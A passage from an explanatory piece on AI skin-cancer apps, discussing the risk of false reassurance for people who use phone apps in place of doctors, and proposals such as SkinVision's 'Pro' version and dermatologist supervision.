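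False reassurance is most harmful to someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor. A family doctor who sees "Monitor" on a DermaSensor can still refer the patient because the lesion looks wrong or has grown, but someone using a phone app alone has only its answer and their own doubts. ConsultantLive reports a study in which people who mistrusted medical professionals were more likely to choose an app over a dermatologist, so some users with the least medical contact may also be the least likely to seek a second opinion.

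One remedy is to involve a doctor. In the "Pro" version that SkinVision launched in June 2026, the clinic sees the patient's photograph, reported symptoms and risk result. In *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) conclude from a randomized experiment that developers should consider having a remote dermatologist supervise the advice so that people trust and follow it. Supervision would also catch some wrong answers, but it takes up the time of dermatologists, whose shortage made a phone app attractive.
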